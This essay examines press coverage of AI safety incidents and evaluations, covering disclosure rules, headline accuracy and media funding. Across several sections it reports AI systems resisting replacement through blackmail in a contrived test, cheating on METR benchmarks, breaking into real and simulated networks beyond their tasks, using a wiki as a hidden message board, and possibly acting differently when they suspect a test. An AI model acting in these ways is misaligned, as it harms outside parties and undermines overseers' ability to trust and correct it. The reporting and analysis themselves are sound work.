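OpenAI tried to make its disclosures more regular in September, after another incident that it had chosen not to make public. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

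OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will decide which cases of misalignment to report. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assess it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

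The weakness is that the most newsworthy incidents will often be complex. Cases that affect people outside OpenAI go on the slow track. According to Tom's Hardware, that would explain why the Medicare breach wasn't among the six reports published on 16 September, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. One of the cases OpenAI did publish, in which a model uploaded a file so that it could cite that file, dated from October 2025.

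Still, the framework is stricter than Google's approach in one important way, because an incident doesn't have to cause harm to qualify. Under the same rule, Google couldn't have justified its silence by saying that nobody was hurt. But the framework is voluntary, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no common standard for disclosing such incidents.

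### Could the law give reporters a public record?

New laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report some incidents to governments, but they won't give journalists much to read. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

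Incident reports go to officials. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The AI Act also binds the authorities to confidentiality. Developers have a reasonable case for confidentiality, since a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies may be more candid if they don't expect their reports to be published. But an anonymised yearly summary won't help a reporter find out what happened in a particular incident.

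The definitions also leave out a lot. California's covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The European one includes serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that reads some non-public files on a statistics portal may well fall outside both, as may a model that guesses a company's password and then stops.

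If official reports stay confidential, reporters depend on people who are willing to talk, but employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI also used to make departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, until press reports in May 2024 led it to drop the practice.

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents if they warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks. It doesn't protect them for telling a newspaper. European whistleblowing rules protect some people who go to the press, but mainly when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent.

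As a result, some of the most useful details come from anonymous sources. Sabin cites one who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on how the tests should run or what safeguards they needed. That helps explain how several companies could make the same mistake, but readers have to take it on trust.

### Do newsrooms have the time and expertise?

Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* interviewed people who study or practise AI journalism. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, thinks speed is the biggest problem. Companies announce new models and features so often that newsrooms can't examine any of them closely, and a story that is even a day late loses much of its value. Reading a long system card properly could easily take more than a day.

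Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, has noticed that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect" in which journalists see everyone on their social media feeds discussing something and rush to cover it. These are informed opinions, but the article includes no count of stories or reporters to support them.

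The coverage of Gemini is an example of swarming. Anews, The Brussels Times, Axios and The Next Web published the story within about a day of the Wall Street Journal report, and took much of their material from that report and a few company statements. Sabin's article for Axios added information from Irregular and the anonymous source, and Constantin's article for The Next Web put the dates side by side. But a reader who saw the story in several places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

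Figures on how many reporters cover AI full time and what training they have would help show whether newsrooms lack people, skills or only time. A reporter without a technical background can ask how many times the evaluator ran the test, whether the safeguards were on, and how the model interpreted the task. Judging whether the answers make sense is harder without knowing, for example, that evaluators often switch safeguards off deliberately.

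Coverage also depends on which desk gets the story. Asianet Newsable's article about the Medicare breach seems to have come from the newsroom of Stocktwits, a social network for investors. It describes the breach clearly, then reports that small investors were "bearish" about OpenAI. One article proves little, but a reporter who writes for investors has more reason to ask what an incident means for a company's value than how the agent got past its restrictions.

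Porto misses follow-up reporting the most. She wants reporters to return to a product and ask whether it worked, whether people adopted it and what the drawbacks were, but by then they have "often moved on to the next new thing". Coverage of incidents has the same problem. On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that it was still trying to reach the third organisation its models had broken into, and that it was discussing an independent review with METR. A month later it was still analysing the incidents. People who read only the first day's stories would not learn the outcome.

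Information Age published a detailed timeline of the Australian case about two months after the prime minister's announcement. It could do so because Senator Fatima Payman had requested the documents and the government released them in November. Journalists cannot make a similar request to a private company, so when an AI breaks into a business instead of a government agency, a fuller account may never follow.

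Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because some newsrooms can investigate AI companies. Reuters reported the wiki incident and The Wall Street Journal reported the Gemini break-ins before the developers had disclosed them. But these newsrooms have far more money and staff than most, and other outlets depend on what they find.

### Are editors right to pass over hypothetical harms?

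Warzel argues that a healthy press should focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. This is a good rule for predictions. When one executive says that AI will take most people's jobs and another says it won't, a reporter can quote both without helping anyone decide who is right. In September 2026, Hugh Linehan made a similar complaint about the arguments over AI and human extinction, writing that media coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers" (Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*).

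An evaluation records what an existing model did under certain conditions. It isn't a prediction, so Warzel's rule is a reason to cover evaluations more. But what the result means outside the laboratory is uncertain. If a model with its safeguards off breaks into a simulated company, criminals couldn't necessarily get the public version to do the same.

In other fields, editors cover warning signs before anyone is hurt, such as cracks in a bridge or a car's poor crash-test results. They can do this partly because engineers know fairly well how cracks lead to collapses and how crash tests relate to deaths on the road. AI evaluators lack comparable evidence linking test results to real-world harm, and a single alarming result may disappear when someone changes the instructions or the test environment. Editors are probably right to pass over one odd result from one laboratory.

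Ignoring a result is harder to defend once several evaluators have found something similar, or once it has happened outside a test. In the incidents at Anthropic and Google, models got into real companies' systems, mostly by simple methods, and at least one carried on after recognising that its target was real. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, told The Wall Street Journal that the underlying problem was models "going outside the bounds of what they should be doing", whether or not they caused damage.

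Aviation investigators study near misses of this kind because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If newspapers wait until an AI system has seriously hurt someone, their readers will hear about the danger only after the easiest chances to prevent the harm have passed. Not every near miss belongs on the front page, and most of those in aviation never get there. But reporters can look up official figures on how often aircraft nearly collide, and nobody publishes equivalent figures for AI agents.

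## What is lost between a research finding and its headline?

Headlines about AI tests usually report the alarming result without the conditions that produced it. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the articles got most of the facts right, but many of the headlines left out that the scenario was invented or that the testers had turned off a safeguard. The researchers' own titles sometimes left out these details too.

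### Did Claude Opus 4 blackmail anyone?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. A few paragraphs describe a test in which the model, acting as an assistant at an invented company, threatened a fictional engineer. The testers had given it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

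The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. The description of the test doesn't include the number of runs.

Anthropic stated the finding's limits in the same document. It designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of them in ordinary use.

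The 84 percent figure describes one situation that Anthropic built to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show how often that situation arises, so the behaviour could still be rare. Similarly, a doctor who taps the right spot below the knee gets a kick almost every time, but people seldom kick while sitting at their desks.

The system card also included a warning from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo had tested a version of the model saved early in training and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic blamed most of the deception on the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely fixed. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the final version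 behaved about as well as other models.

In June, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of 16 models from several developers, extended the test to more invented companies. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals and let them send emails without approval. According to the study's highlights, reposted by beSpacific, models from every developer turned against their company "in at least some cases" when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers had seen no evidence of this in real deployments. But Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test, so the results can't be dismissed as just play-acting.

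The headlines in May varied a lot. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentions the fictional emails in its text, but its headline leaves out the test. The Decoder's headline went further, stating that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced. The article made clear that this happened in tests, but anyone who saw only the headline would assume a real engineer had been blackmailed.

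PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84 percent blackmail rate in its full headline but did not mention that the company in the test was invented. It also quoted Apollo's finding about strategic deception without saying that the finding concerned an early snapshot of the model, so readers would naturally apply it to the model on sale.

Other outlets fit more into their headlines. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* kept the word "test", and Notebookcheck kept both the rate and the fact that it came from tests. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in its article and explained that the model had no ethical options, which is the most important detail and the hardest to fit into a headline.

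The omitted details make the finding less frightening, but it is still bad. A trustworthy assistant would accept being replaced even if blackmail were the only alternative. The test suggests that Claude Opus 4 often wouldn't, at least when its instructions encouraged it to think about its own goals.

The May headlines also made the problem look specific to Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his technology blog, Willison notes that the blackmail attracted a lot of attention and that Anthropic used the June study to emphasise that other companies' models did similar things. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reported that study as showing that leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions" under enough pressure, omitting the study's qualifier "in at least some cases".

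### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different answers. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A horizon of 11 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can run for 11 hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

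According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent.

The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

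Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent, so its time horizon is probably shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is longer than a day. If the researchers discard the five cases of cheating, they lose half their data, and the model has solved three of the remaining five, or 60 percent.

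METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed for the same reason:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

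Reporters mostly avoided choosing a single number. R&D World gave all three estimates and quoted METR's warning about them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave a range of 11.3 to over 270 hours and called the figures barely usable. Transformer gave 11.3 hours as the result under METR's normal rule and put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is reasonable, but it relies on an estimate that could be between 5 and 40 hours.

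Journalists probably kept the caveat here because it was the best part of the story. A model that cheats too much to be measured is more interesting than one with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and Transformer's headline is close to METR's conclusion. If METR had been unsure for a duller reason, such as having too few long tasks, journalists might well have put a number in their headlines.

The Decoder claimed in its headline that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any model before it. METR had reported only that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated using one particular harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. METR added that the instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

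METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. These two points were even less likely to reach a headline, because most readers would assume the opposite and explaining them takes at least a paragraph.

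OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it could be published. METR wrote that the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Decoder called it an "independent evaluation", which is accurate in that OpenAI didn't run the tests, but suggests METR had more freedom than it did.

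### What does 29.2 percent mean without its conditions?

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that depends heavily on two conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked an OpenAI model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's programs rely on. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

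The first condition is that AISI used language models to simulate the outside world, so nothing Astra did reached a real computer. The second is that AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

Without the word "simulated" in the headline, readers would think that a government institute had let a model attack real software projects in three runs out of ten. They could also confuse the result with the incident AISI reported in August, which affected real people because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

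Without "switched off", the 29.2 percent seems to describe the product that OpenAI sells. A business using Astra might conclude that the model would attack outsiders in nearly a third of its security tasks. AISI's result doesn't measure how often that would happen, because the public model has safeguards and AISI chose scenarios to look for this behaviour.

People can also take too much reassurance from both conditions. Switching off a filter stops it from blocking an attack but doesn't make the model attempt one. Astra may also have detected signs that its surroundings were fake and behaved differently, which could have affected the rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI called this the main limitation of its results but still thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

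AISI's title and the one-line summary on its blog page both include "in simulations" but leave out the fact that safeguards were missing. Constantin's headline does the same, but the line beneath it adds that the classifiers were off. Help Net Security left both conditions out of its headline but included them in the second paragraph.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply-chain attacks) also left both out of the headline but explained them in the text. It ended by adding, without giving a source, that OpenAI had suspended the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because safeguards might not be enough for future models.

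A reader who combines the phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline with the 29.2 percent figure will think that clear instructions made little difference, when they prevented most of the attacks. The 29.2 percent comes from the main tests. AISI then repeated the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, telling the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Constantin reports that full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The headline is true of the four runs in which the model still carried out a full attack.

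The comparison between models also depends on the test. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. Astra did much worse than Sol in another set of tests, but the results can both be correct because a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in hacking exercises. A headline calling the new model either safer or more dangerous would be defensible, but it would reflect only half the evidence.

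Headlines can also mislead by giving the most extreme of several correct numbers. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* used the time from the fastest of Astra's 12 runs. The median run took about 15 hours, as the article reports, so the headline makes the model seem about three times as fast as it typically was.

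The same headline leaves out that the network was simulated, a detail Mathur kept in the title *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits that would not fit in a headline: nobody was defending the network, AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. None of this undoes the main result, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

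### Does the exaggeration start with journalists?

In health research, much of the exaggeration in the news is already in the press release. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the journal article.

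| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is the closest parallel to AI safety research. Leaving out "in mice" makes a laboratory finding read as a claim about patients, much as leaving out "simulated" makes a test read as a real attack. When the press release avoided this error, 90 percent of the news stories did too.

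The study can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same findings. But reporters with little time often work from the press release, so copying is a likely explanation. Journalists also added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows.

Exaggerating in press releases didn't seem to get universities more coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) looked at press releases from scientific journals and found no sign that caveats put reporters off. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original analysis with British press releases from 2014 and 2015, and again found that exaggerated news tended to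 follow exaggerated press releases.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated claims about cause and effect in press releases after the 2014 study came out. The 2014 study attracted attention in British universities and may have influenced press officers, but other things also changed in those years, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement the study caused.

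The AI cases fit this research only partly, because some headlines left out caveats that researchers had made easy to find. METR put its doubts at the top of its post, and the coverage led with them. AISI put "simulations" in its title but not the disabled safeguards, and the headlines that followed left out the safeguards too. But Help Net Security and Punto Informatico also dropped "simulations". Anthropic explained that its blackmail scenario was fictional in the same passage as the 84 percent figure, and several headlines still left that out.

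The comparison with health news also has a limit. Sumner and colleagues could check press releases against peer-reviewed articles, but a system card usually has no such article behind it, and the developer writes both the card and the announcement. According to Socket, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra left out findings by outside testers that appear in the system card. A reporter could notice this by comparing the two documents, but not if the system card had left out the findings too.

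### Do safety researchers rely too much on anecdotes?

Some researchers think the problem starts earlier, with the experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The criticism is notable because they work at AISI, which runs such experiments itself.

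Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the best-known case, a chimpanzee called Nim appeared to form sentences in sign language, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues say that people studying AI scheming should avoid three mistakes made by the ape researchers, who attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

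The blackmail test shows why the criticism is hard to dismiss. The 84 percent figure is a rate rather than an anecdote, but it comes from one striking story, and people remember the story. The word "blackmail" also suggests a scheming employee, but Anthropic reported that the model nearly always described such actions openly. Summerfield and colleagues define scheming as covert, so this behavior doesn't meet their definition.

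Defenders of this research can reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. An engineer who sees a supposedly fireproof material burn once doesn't need a representative sample before reporting it. This is a good reason to publish such cases, but it doesn't settle what they mean. The chimpanzee Nim did make the signs, for example. The dispute was about why, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't have resolved it.

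Experiments that change one thing at a time provide a better answer, and some later work has come closer to doing this. *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models instead of one, which made it harder to argue that the blackmail was a quirk of Claude, but its scenarios still left the models few options. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra went further by comparing three models, counting complete attacks, and then changing the instructions.

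That last step, clarifying the instructions, addresses the critics' main concern because it tests an explanation for the attacks. If Astra had been determined to attack, clearer instructions should have made little difference. The drop from 26 attacks in 50 runs to 4 in 49 suggests that much of the behaviour came from a loose reading of what the task allowed. The four remaining attacks need another explanation. The model may also have behaved better partly because it suspected a test.

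## Whose interests shape the coverage?

AI developers, publishers and donors all have a stake in how the news covers AI, and each can influence it. Developers clearly affect when reporters write about AI and whom they quote, and donors pay for reporting that might not otherwise exist. It's much harder to show that anybody's money has changed what a particular story concluded.

### How do developers influence the news?

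Favorable coverage helps an AI developer attract customers, investors and staff. The developer also controls much of what a reporter needs. It decides who can try a model before release, who interviews the chief executive and when an announcement comes out. It can also offer one outlet an exclusive, which brings that outlet readers and gives the developer a story based mostly on its own executives' words.

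Carma, a firm that sells media monitoring to communications departments, analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that 57 percent of the coverage was positive, but that the optimism rose around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements and faded between them. Chief executives accounted for 43 percent of the top commentators. OpenAI's Sam Altman got a third of the attention given to AI leaders.

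Developers choose their launch dates, so they largely control when the good news appears. A launch often is good news, at least for people who want a better product, so this doesn't show that reporters go easy on developers.

Access could also make reporters more cautious. Someone who hopes to interview Altman next month has a reason to be gentle now. This pressure is hard to document because there is usually no record of the questions reporters didn't ask. It doesn't always work, since reporters uncovered both OpenAI's wiki incident and Gemini's break-ins.

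### Do warnings about AI help to sell it?

Some critics think that talk of AI's dangers is a form of advertising, because a product that could threaten the world must be very powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. His essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021) was about technology in general. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* (Belshaw) links the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In that example, Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta's technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and anyone who warns that Meta can control minds is helping him convince them.

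Vinsel wrote long before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A company planning to do so has an even more direct reason to impress investors, though investors may also worry about lawsuits and strict regulation.

In September 2026, an opinion article on the site Science and Culture applied a similar argument to AI. It claimed that insiders' panic is often tied to their personal stake in the problem and its solutions, and that the drama makes technology reporters seem more important too. Its example of Bill Gates is weak. The article accused him of proposing to give Silicon Valley the powers of government, but in the passage it quoted, he wanted a democratic process, rather than the AI companies, to decide.

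Nielsen describes a related complaint from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that news about possible extinction diverts attention from current problems such as discrimination and AI's energy use. But such news made up about 3 percent of AI articles, at least until October 2024, which is too little to divert much attention.

If warnings were good publicity, Anthropic should have benefited most, since it presents itself as the cautious developer. But Carma found that Anthropic got only 4 percent of the coverage of AI companies in 2025, compared with 22 percent for OpenAI, and that its emphasis on safety didn't make its coverage substantially more positive. This is only weak evidence against the charge that the warnings are publicity, because ChatGPT was much better known than Claude. Anthropic's warnings may also have impressed investors or governments without leading to many articles.

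Google didn't disclose Gemini's break-ins until reporters found out, and OpenAI did the same with the wiki incident, so neither company seems to have thought that these stories would help it sell anything. The charge that developers publicise AI's dangers as marketing is more plausible when a developer announces that a model is dangerously good at something customers may want, such as finding security flaws, than when the story is about an agent ignoring its instructions, which is much harder to advertise.

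Many warnings also come from people who don't sell AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, gains nothing when OpenAI sells more subscriptions. But outside evaluators and campaigners have their own interests, since alarming results can bring them attention and donations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Science and Culture quotes, calls the people who predict catastrophe "fabulous at getting publicity" and thinks they may have raised close to a billion dollars. In the same passage, he also writes that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks.

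Some insiders have given up money to speak. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave a warning when he left Anthropic before his equity vested, according to NDTV. That is hard to explain as salesmanship, although sincere people can still be wrong. Pausing a release is expensive too. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which presumably cost it some sales. A company that only wanted to seem dangerous could have issued the warning and released the model anyway.

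A warning can be true even when there is a marketing motive behind it. Burglar alarm makers profit from the fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. When such a motive exists, reporters have good reason to seek confirmation from someone who doesn't profit.

### Do deals and lawsuits with AI companies affect the news?

Many publishers have a financial relationship with the AI companies they cover. Some sell these companies a licence to use their articles, and others are suing them for using articles without one. Nieman Lab (2025) counted 19 publishers and news organisations with ties to OpenAI in January 2025, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde. A few months earlier, the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune were still pursuing lawsuits, while Vox Media, which owns The Verge, had signed a licensing deal (Techyes, 2024). Later deals and rulings have probably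 made both accounts out of date.

A publisher with a licensing deal has a reason to want the AI developer to do well, while one that is suing the developer has a reason to make it look bad. Either interest could influence editors even if nobody tells them what to write. But comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether this happens, because publishers that sue may already have been more hostile to AI. A better study would compare how each outlet's coverage changed after its deal with how coverage changed at similar outlets that signed nothing. It would also have to look separately at stories about the developer that signed the deal, since a newspaper paid by OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour Google.

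Developers also give money to news organisations. In 2023 OpenAI gave New York University what Axios' *OpenAI funds new journalism ethics initiative* (2023) describes as the company's first academic grant for journalism. A year later, OpenAI and Microsoft funded a programme with the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that newspapers such as The Seattle Times would each get $500,000 to hire someone for two years to work on AI projects. Half of the programme's $10 million was credits for the companies' own products. Engadget called the programme "a small olive branch" after the lawsuits.

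ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, also joined the Lenfest programme, but it credits the institute and another foundation with funding its two fellows (ProPublica).

Axios itself receives money from OpenAI, which agreed in January 2025 to fund four new Axios local newsrooms. According to Nieman Lab, this was the first time OpenAI had paid for newsrooms directly. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, had previously complained about the "welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". Axios has also published exclusives about OpenAI's other donations. In one, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), OpenAI's Tom Rubin says the company supports such partnerships because they show that AI can benefit society. Axios's readers have good reason to want to know about the money, although none of this proves that Axios covers OpenAI more gently.

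Rubin's remark describes fairly candidly what OpenAI gains. Most of these grants pay for local news or for software, so they affect reporting on AI safety only indirectly, if at all. A newsroom that builds its tools with OpenAI's credits may come to depend on those credits, and an editor may hesitate to upset a company that pays part of the budget.

Newsrooms that depend on a donor can lose their funding even if the donor never interferes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Google and Facebook each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and Meta later ended most of its funding. The head of the American Journalism Project, which receives money from OpenAI, agreed that AI companies might do the same.

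### Why did OpenAI buy a talk show?

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology and business talk show that airs live for three hours every weekday. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first purchase of a media company, at an undisclosed price. The show has only 58,000 YouTube subscribers, according to Net Influencer, but its guests have included Zuckerberg, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and its sponsors included Google's Gemini.

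OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. But according to the same announcement, the show now belongs to OpenAI's strategy department and reports to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Its staff will also use their "comms and marketing instincts" to help OpenAI outside the show. It's hard to see how people who help promote a company can also cover it independently.

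Altman said he didn't expect TBPN's hosts to go any easier on OpenAI (Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026)). He may mean it, but an owner can influence coverage without giving orders, because the hosts know who pays them and that OpenAI can close the show or replace them.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the conflict of interest matters less than OpenAI's new position "closer to where opinions are formed". That seems right about TBPN's viewers, many of whom run or invest in technology companies. Very few members of the public will get their AI news from TBPN, so the purchase could affect them mainly through what those viewers later say.

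OpenAI can shape TBPN's coverage because it owns the show, but that doesn't establish whether it has done so. An easy way to check would be to compare how much time TBPN gave to the 2026 Medicare breach, which embarrassed OpenAI, with how much it gave to Gemini's break-ins that year, and how critical the hosts were each time.

### Who pays for reporters to cover AI?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs the largest donor-funded programme described here. The nonprofit pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism and nine months at a host newsroom, on salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows (Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*). The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the centre planned for 20 in 2026, according to its fundraising page on Manifund. Hosts have included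 Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News and the Guardian.

In October 2026 the centre announced that it would also give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 for an NPR reporting team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The centre's priorities include basic explainers and reporting on incidents, both of which ordinary AI coverage often lacks.

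Nearly all of the centre's money comes from people who worry about severe risks from AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a database entry compiled from public sources, lists about $26 million in grants since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of it. The foundation manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is also a major funder of effective altruism, and many people in that movement think AI could cause a catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another 8 percent.

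*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the centre as "close to the AI safety movement". Its donors want the public and politicians to take AI risks seriously, and more reporting on the subject could help.

The Tarbell Center tries to separate its donors from the reporting. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000, lets host newsrooms direct the fellows' work and asks those newsrooms to disclose its support (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Proof News, a newsroom that also relies on donors, is slightly stricter and names everyone who gives $5,000 a year (Proof News).

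### How good are the objections to Tarbell?

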